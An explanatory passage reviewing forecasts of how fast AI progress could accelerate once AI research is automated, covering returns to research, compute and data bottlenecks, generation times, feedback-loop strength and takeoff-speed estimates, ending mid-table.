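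Much of the final number depends on judgement. The second row of the table doubles r because Davidson and Houlden estimate that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as running four times as many copies, which is two doublings. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, roughly at the threshold, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

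The correction for fixed computing power matters even more. Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 3, partly because they think improvements after the main training run depend less on large experiments. If they had divided 4 by three, as Ho and Whitfill do, their final estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and spread probability evenly across it on a log scale, so r is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. That puts the chance that r is above 1 at about 58%.

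As a check, they also considered only the efficiency of running AI systems, so they didn't have to convert greater ability into a number of copies. This gave a value of r between about 1 and 2. The case for r above 1 therefore depends a little less on that conversion, but the check starts from the same computer-vision data.

### A tenfold pace after 17 months

If r is above 1, the equation also gives the speed of the acceleration. Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, described earlier, comes from this equation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the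 last.

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine to simplify the sum. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Its length in months | Months since full automation | Months of software progress at the old pace | Average speed-up so far | Pace afterwards |
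|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 31.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 40.5 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

A larger r would not change the average of 2.4 much, because the tenfold pace would come sooner but less progress would have accumulated by then. If the pace rises smoothly under this equation from its present level to ten times that, it averages about 2.6 times the present level, whatever λ and β are. For the pace to average ten times today's from the day of full automation, it would have to reach about 22,000 times today's by the end, with software doubling every nine minutes.

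When the pace reaches tenfold also depends on how long the first doubling takes. With Eth and Davidson's figure of 6 months instead of 4.5, it would take about 23 months to reach a tenfold pace rather than 17. The value of λ matters more. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is reasonably accurate even though the data cannot determine λ and β separately.

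Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 for the same exponent. With an r of about 1.4, this reduces β to 0.43, so each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. The pace would reach ten times today's after about 20 doublings and 37 months, more than twice as long as in the original example. With an accurate estimate of r, forecasters would therefore know whether progress accelerates, but would still be unsure by a factor of two or more about how soon.

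All of these paces are for software alone, so with a fixed stock of chips overall progress would speed up by less.

### The jump at the start

Chan and colleagues' example starts at today's pace. This makes the acceleration easier to show, but it leaves out the immediate jump that Eth and Davidson expect when millions of AI researchers arrive. The equation can't give a realistic size for that jump if λ is 1.40. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is a 10,000-fold increase, which would make progress 10,000^1.40, or about 400,000, times as fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It has no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time.

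Davidson and Houlden include computing power for experiments as a second input, which lowers the exponent on labour. In their central case, labour and computing power are equally important, so the exponent for parallel researchers is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The same 10,000-fold increase would then make progress about 16 times as fast.

Their own definition of full automation is more modest. They assume a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3). Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, speeding progress up to about 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5), because the work doesn't have to be divided among more researchers. Together, the two effects make software progress about 15 times as fast.

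Other methods gave different answers. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers, asked for the total | 10 |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of speed-up | 28 |
| Researchers asked how they would fare with a tenth of their computing power | 21 |
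| AI 2027, a scenario forecast, for AI that codes better than people | 5 |
| AI 2027, for AI that does all AI research better than people | 417 |
| The research equation above | 15 |

The first two figures are twice the researchers' typical answers of 5 and 14, because Davidson and Houlden convert overall progress to software progress. Oddly, the same five people gave a total almost three times as high when they considered the sources one at a time. They may have counted some gains twice, or found it hard to imagine the total. Five people is also a small sample for a forecast.

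Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, measured against the pace from 2020 to 2024. They went lower than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easier improvements before full automation. Recent data support this reasoning. If METR is right that AI has already contributed to a doubling of Anthropic's pace, part of the eightfold speed-up has already happened and won't add to the jump at full automation.

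### How much room software has

The simulation also needs a limit, since software can't improve forever on a fixed set of chips. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden first compare AI with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, while a person's brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI training could therefore become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

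Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much more efficient learning could be than it is in the human brain. People live too briefly to take in as much data as their brains could use, and they spend little of their lives on material relevant to AI research. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by between 3 and 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by between 3 and 100. Multiplying all of these guesses gives a gain of between 4 and 14 factors of ten. They lower the upper figure to 10 factors of ten, because 14 seems extreme to them and some of the gains may overlap.

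Altogether, this leaves room for 6 to 16 tenfold gains before the limit. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. In a median case with 11 years of room, progress therefore speeds up only for about the first two years' worth of gains and then begins to slow.

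Nobody knows whether returns decline this way. Davidson and Houlden say that r could fall much sooner, perhaps because further improvements need enormous experiments, or it could stay near its present value until software is close to the limit.

### Simulating the years after full automation

The calculation itself is short. It starts with software that doubled every 3 months before full automation and divides this by the initial speed-up. The 3 months refer to doublings in the equivalent number of parallel copies, a different unit from Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months for training efficiency. Each later doubling follows the rule:

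next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the exponent on parallel labour, with a median of 0.3 and a range from 0.15 to 0.6. After each doubling, r falls slightly towards zero. With the median values, the first doubling raises the pace by only 3.5%, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' example. Almost all the speed-up in a typical run comes from the initial jump. Even with r at 3.6, the top of its range, the first doubling would raise the pace by 16%.

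Davidson and Houlden ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges and counted how often the resulting software progress amounted to three or ten years of overall AI progress.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20% and caution readers against trusting more than one significant figure. For comparison, GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced mostly rambling text, came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

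If r stays at 1, software improves at a constant pace set by the initial speed-up. They assume software supplied only half of recent progress, so making three years of overall progress in one year would require a software speed-up of 6, and making ten years of progress would require 20.

Davidson and Houlden treat initial speed-ups of 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 as equally likely. This puts about 60% of the probability above 6 and 17% above 20. With r fixed at 1 and no limit on software, the chances would be about 60% for three years of progress and 17% for ten, close to the 57% and 18% in the full simulation. Anyone who thinks an initial speed-up of 8 is too high would lower the three-year figure. If the range ran from 1 to 16 instead, the same simplified calculation would give about 35%.

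For ten years of progress, the close match is partly a coincidence. In 40% of the runs, software reaches its limit before ten years' worth of progress, so no speed-up could be enough. High values of r offset these runs because they can turn a moderate jump into a much faster pace. This shows in the table, where two-thirds of the runs that fit ten years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, an average factor of at least 30. The simulation gives a modest chance of a very fast explosion and a larger chance of several years of progress in one year, with less probability in between than the two headline numbers suggest.

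In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. Because this simulation starts earlier, when more of the easy gains remain, Davidson and Houlden used a median r of 1.7 and raised the limit on total improvement by a factor of 1,000. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years rose to 32%, though they still describe that outcome as somewhat unlikely. All versions hold the number of chips fixed after full automation, so any growth in computing power would add to the progress. The simulations also leave out pauses for people to check whether the new systems are safe.

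### How much the inputs can support

The limits drew the strongest criticism when *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI researchers and forecasters. One commenter argued that the paper was far more detailed than its evidence justified. For instance, the paper estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning method could raise efficiency between 3-fold and 30-fold. The commenter asked why the upper figure was not 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly rule those out, and worried that people would see the equations and simulated probabilities and assume that strong evidence lay behind them.

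Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input in several ways. He agreed that the estimates of the limits were especially speculative. He had asked people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain and how large each gain might be. He also agreed that it was misleading to say at the start of the paper that it would evaluate "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be, so he removed the word and added more warnings about the limits. He said an earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers found them excessive.

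He disagreed that a rough guess without the model would have been better. He argued that writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see how the result changes, and that the evidence was at least as good as in earlier forecasts of the same kind. He is right about the first point, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more accurate, and the range for the limits still comes mainly from informal guesses.

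Another reader doubted, much as Ord does, that more copies can substitute for greater ability. Davidson answered that he estimates how much a slightly more capable researcher speeds up work today, and assumes that each further step in ability helps by the same proportion. His median values imply that a tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training makes research about four times as fast. He checked this using a survey of AI researchers and a separate estimate of how ability grows with effective compute, and got only about 2.2 times. This suggested to him that he may have given greater ability too much weight, which would make his r too high.

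A reader in the forum discussion also found an addition error. The original paper put the upper limit at 12 factors of ten above the human brain, before the reduction to 10, but the reader added up the individual guesses and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum and reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 instead of 10 to see how much the choice mattered. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%.

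## What could hold the acceleration back

Millions of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train new models, and time to finish training them. People might also have to keep doing some of the work. Any of these could slow AI progress after automation. New ideas also get harder to find, but the returns to research effort (r) already include that effect.

### Computing power for experiments

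A shortage of computing power is one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI researchers test ideas by training models. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

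How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a larger workforce can get by with fewer chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers help less and less unless the company also adds chips.

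In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two models of the same data. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

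The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest training runs grew faster than the price fell, so each full-size experiment became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If the company now uses 50 times as much computing power per researcher, σ measured in calculations is about 1.7 (log 50 ÷ log 10). Measured in full-size experiments, the price has risen tenfold and the number per researcher has halved, so σ is about 0.3 (log 2 ÷ log 10).

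The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. If experiments do have to grow, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it makes experiments and the main training run more efficient by the same proportion. AI systems doing research could ease the problem if they became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

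If σ is above 1, r alone determines whether progress accelerates. If σ is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible because it would mean that even a fixed human workforce could set off an explosion.

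A σ below 1 can still allow a large speed-up if it is close to 1. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, Whitfill and Wu's equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would multiply total research effort by at most 1.5 if σ is 0.5, but by up to about 38 if σ is 0.9.

The data are too weak to say which of these cases applies. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs in their second model, never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and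 year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would distort both results if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. With another method, the estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

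Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. This could be cheaper if AI systems supplied the labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would cost almost nothing, but the answers would be guesses about conditions the managers have never worked in.

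More chips would ease the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, but the reference pace already includes that growth. For chips to speed progress up, the stock would have to grow faster, perhaps because AI systems design better chips or run the factories that make them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives very rough odds of 65% that AI-designed chips alone could sustain accelerating progress, 80% that automated chip production could, and 50% that the software loop could. The odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and the chip loops would take much longer to get going than the software loop.

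### Training data

Internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of AI progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems better than they are.

When a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning reduces the need for both. AI research suits this method well, since an AI agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less, because feedback may require slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most software progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

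If the method works for AI research but not for much else, AI progress could accelerate narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI software. A company could make ten years of progress in those abilities within a year while its systems' other abilities improved at close to the old pace.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Even a small amount of work that AI can't speed up would limit the total. Suppose AI does 90% of AI research 100 times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 10 days for the human part and 0.9 days for the rest, so research would be about 9 times as fast. The general formula, for a share s of unaccelerated work and a speed-up of k for the rest, is:

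total speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of work at the old speed | Total speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Total speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 67 | 200 |

If AI did its part of the work 100 times as fast, progress could speed up by a factor of 10, to a decade in a year, with about 9% of the work still done at the old speed. It could not speed up by a factor of 120, to a decade in a month. Even if AI did its part instantly, a factor of 120 would require that less than 1% of the work stay at the old speed.

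The best reply is that the share of tasks not yet automated may keep shrinking. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that fast enough automation could in principle set off explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Their result requires automation to advance quickly in both hardware and software. They model a network in which progress in one area speeds up others. Cunningham and colleagues, using the same framework, explain that growth accelerates when the combined strength of all the feedback loops exceeds 1, so strong feedback through chips or revenue can make up for weak feedback through software. This result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

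*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out similar conditions for software alone, with the number of chips and people fixed. In the model, improvements in AI reduce the share of tasks that only people can do, but never to zero. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that are left. The company can also replace some human work with extra automated work, for instance by running more analyses when it is short of expert judgement.

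This flexibility raises the limit a lot. If people have to do a share h of the tasks, the most research the company could do with unlimited AI labour is:

maximum research = research by people alone × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0, and a human share of 10% limits research effort to ten times its old level, as in the simple calculation. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times the old level. Progress would speed up by less than research effort because of duplicated work.

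Automating more tasks is not enough, however, because it spreads the same chips over more work. If the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human staff, total research can't exceed ten times the old level, even if AI can do every task. So for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining tasks quickly and also do more work per chip. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research, which has to be above 1.

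| Requirement | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| AI does more work per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. The amount of work per chip was the tighter constraint in 80% of them and the main source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten.

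The 3.45 deserves less trust than its place in the table suggests. Tadepalli derived it from METR's time horizons, so it holds only if AI keeps taking over longer research tasks as quickly as it has mastered METR's self-contained, checkable ones. If AI stays poor at even a few tasks, such as choosing what to investigate, the human share will stop shrinking and the acceleration will end, however quickly AI masters the rest. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training. Including them could only lower the 49% probability of an explosion.

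### The time each generation takes

A company has to build an improved AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time and argues that most models neglect it. The growth equation behind r treats progress as continuous, as if each discovery immediately improved the researchers who made it.

He illustrates its importance with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), so infinitely many doublings happen within that time.

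If each generation takes some minimum time, the number of doublings can't become infinite in a finite time. The table shows how many doublings are completed with no minimum, with a minimum of one month per doubling, and with a minimum of three months.

| Time since the start | No minimum | At least 1 month | At least 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.5 years | 3 | 3 | 3 |
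| 4 years | infinitely many | 6 | 5 |
| 5 years | – | 18 | 9 |

The three versions are identical for three and a half years, so no one could tell them apart from early data. Later, the pace settles at 24 times the original with a one-month minimum. With a three-month minimum it settles at 8 times, so this loop would never reach a decade of progress in a year.

Ord proves more generally that capability can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, however large the gains per generation. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall that far. An agent can already rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, and the gains would probably soon run out without changes to the model itself. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's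 most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Ord's argument is much stronger against infinite growth than against a tenfold speed-up. He expects that progress could speed up as generation times fall, then continue at a steady but much faster pace, and finally level off. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

Training time is a more immediate limit. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each generation needs such a run and can't start before the last one finishes, a company gets at most four generations a year. To fit a decade of progress into that year, each generation would have to bring 2.5 years of progress at the reference pace, almost as much as the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. A decade of progress in a month would leave too little time for even one such run.

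Companies could shorten their training runs. A one-month run uses a third of the computing power of a three-month run on the same chips. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year at the reference pace, as Davidson and Houlden assume, this threefold cut would set a company back by about six months of progress. That setback would happen once. The company could then complete twelve generations a year, each of which would need to bring ten months of progress to achieve a decade's progress in a year. With week-long runs, the one-off setback would be about 13 months of progress, and each generation would need to bring only ten weeks of progress. This assumes that software gains can replace computing power and that designing and testing a new system takes no extra time.

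Chan and colleagues mention two other ways to avoid long training runs, though they say it is unclear how far either could go. Companies can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or they can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training.

### Research that has to happen in order

Adding researchers also helps less when one step depends on the result of another. Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) when they warn that the usual growth equations may not hold for extremely large workforces. In those equations, extra researchers always help a little. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent, a second 10,000-fold increase in researchers would raise the speed-up from 16 times to about 250. If some results have to come before others, the true speed-up must level off at some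 unknown point.

When research steps have to happen in order, faster thinking shortens the time spent thinking but not the experiments in between. If half the time goes to thinking and half to waiting for results, researchers who think 30 times as fast would finish only about 1.9 times as fast, however many of them there were. The speedup would be much larger if they also found ways to learn from shorter experiments.

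### Ceilings on software

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say accelerating growth is always part of an S-shaped curve that flattens near physical limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that software has room for 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, which would put its limit far away, but some parts of AI software could reach their limits much sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still have much room to improve.

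Uneven progress could also hold the acceleration back. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power (50% + 5%), so it is about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that process alone could never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the software that are easy to test and then stalls until it learns to improve the rest. A company could easily mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion.

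The limits of present methods may also hold back the acceleration. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system the same chips could run. An intelligence explosion could therefore end far below the physical limits, at a level that depends on the kind of AI that started it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's loop is strong enough to be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

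- the return to research, or how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort;
- the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant e).

If the product is above 1, the loop is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Studies of how scores rise with training compute give 6.5 for the third quantity, so each index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) for the loop to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The loop has therefore been about 60% as strong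 as it would need to be, though they see ample evidence that it has become stronger recently.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this growth rate, and each implies a different threshold if research inputs still triple every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain needed per index point |
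|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Main training run, leading models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Main training run, the estimate they use | 3 times | 15% |
| All software improvements | 10 times | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. That seems hard to reconcile with the modest acceleration so far, but it shows how few possibilities the available data rule out. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra input brings less than proportional progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold for a self-sustaining loop is higher.

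The 9% may also be too high. In METR's survey, the estimated boost from AI to the value of people's work rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year. With the index rising 14 points a year, that is an increase of only about 3% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to calculate the gain from spending. It equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 that reflects how much greater ability is worth compared with more copies. Companies don't publish that share, but if it were 10%, each index point would add 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to become about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Ramez Naam puts the shortfall in the same range in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

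The shortfall could shrink quickly, because companies spend a larger share of their research budgets on running AI researchers as they hand more research to AI. With the higher factor of 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold once that share was about half. With the lower factor of 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The estimates behind this factor are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

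A loop can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that, as long as people and chips keep increasing, a loop at a constant 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually make software progress about two and a half times as fast as without AI's help. At 90%, progress would be ten times as fast. With their central figures, reaching 90% takes a gain of about 14% per index point, compared with 15% for a self-sustaining loop. A decade of software progress in a year is therefore possible without an explosion, although at a constant strength the pace would take several years to build up.

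## How long from one level of capability to the next

Several forecasters have used feedback loops and bottlenecks like these to estimate how long takeoff will last. Their central estimates run from under a year to about five years, with some chance that it takes decades. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of start and end points. One forecaster starts when AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, while others start when it can replace a company's programmers.

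### Two older definitions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotra calls this the classic definition in a post on Planned Obsolescence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. A one-year takeoff, which many people now call fast, is only moderate by his standards.

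In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. At about 3% growth a year, world output now takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

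Christiano's test for a fast takeoff can be applied only after output has doubled within a year, if it ever does. The result also depends on how quickly firms put AI to use. A takeoff would count as fast even if laboratories took a decade to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, as long as growth stayed ordinary during that decade and output then doubled within a year.

The word "slow" can also mislead. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that if a slow and a fast takeoff reach human-level AI on the same date, AI is more capable in the slow one at every moment before then, so people would feel its effects earlier.

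### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and AI that could do 50% might already have transformed the economy.

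He then divides the distance between the two levels by the speed at which AI crosses it. His best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is weak. More and less able people differ little in brain size, which suggests a small gap. But computers can remember far more than people and learn from far more data, so they may master the tasks that suit them long before the rest, which suggests a large gap.

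Davidson calculated the crossing time in several ways.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple version in which AI doesn't help with research | 8 years |
| Fuller model of human investment, still without AI's help | 12 years |
| The same model with AI automating research on the way | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary at random | 3 years |

In the simple version, the effective compute of the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to one run. The average is about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years, so closing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years.

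Automation shortens the time from one level of capability to the next because AI can help before it can do every task. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster still. AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. In the fuller model, these effects cut the time from 12 years to 5.

The last two years of the reduction come from how Davidson handles uncertainty. In some of his random draws, AGI is easy to train. If AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap between the 20% level and AGI can't be larger than 1,000-fold. Such draws reduce the median gap to about 2,000-fold and the time to cross it to about four years. In other draws, AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens that time by another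 year.

After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson kept a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. His median is five years for the period between AI being able to do 20% of the tasks in AI research and being able to do all of them. This period starts earlier because he expects AI to have automated more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

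These figures describe what AI could do. In a separate post, Davidson guessed that firms would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if AI does what people intend.

His best guess for the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, was less than a year. He did not focus on this stage and relied on a simpler argument, that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten.

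Astral Codex Ten quotes an example of this reasoning. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, ideas might be so much harder to find that a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company running 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a human researcher, could do that work in about two weeks (4 million ÷ 100 million = 0.04 years), though the figure in the quoted example is about a month. Both figures are too optimistic if the AGIs duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments.

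Davidson has since become more cautious about the feedback from software, lowering his estimate of the returns to research effort (r) from 2 to the 1.2 he used in his simulation with Houlden. Going by that simulation, his old estimate of under a year is still more likely than not to be right if superintelligence is three years of progress beyond automated research, but probably wrong if it is ten.

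The 2023 model also underestimated how fast computing power and algorithms would improve, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Newer data moves the 2023 model's median date for AGI about a decade earlier.

An earlier AGI can go with either a faster or a slower takeoff. If AGI is easier to train than Davidson assumed, it arrives sooner, and the gap between AI that can help with research and AGI is probably smaller. But if AGI is as hard to train as he assumed and the gap is larger, AI that can help with research arrives earlier and brings AGI forward. When Davidson kept the difficulty of AGI fixed and narrowed the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years, AGI arrived three years later.

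### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the supply of computing power then stops growing. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from each level of capability to the next, and how much AI at each level would speed them up.

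| Level | What the AI can do | Speed-up factor | Years people alone would need to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
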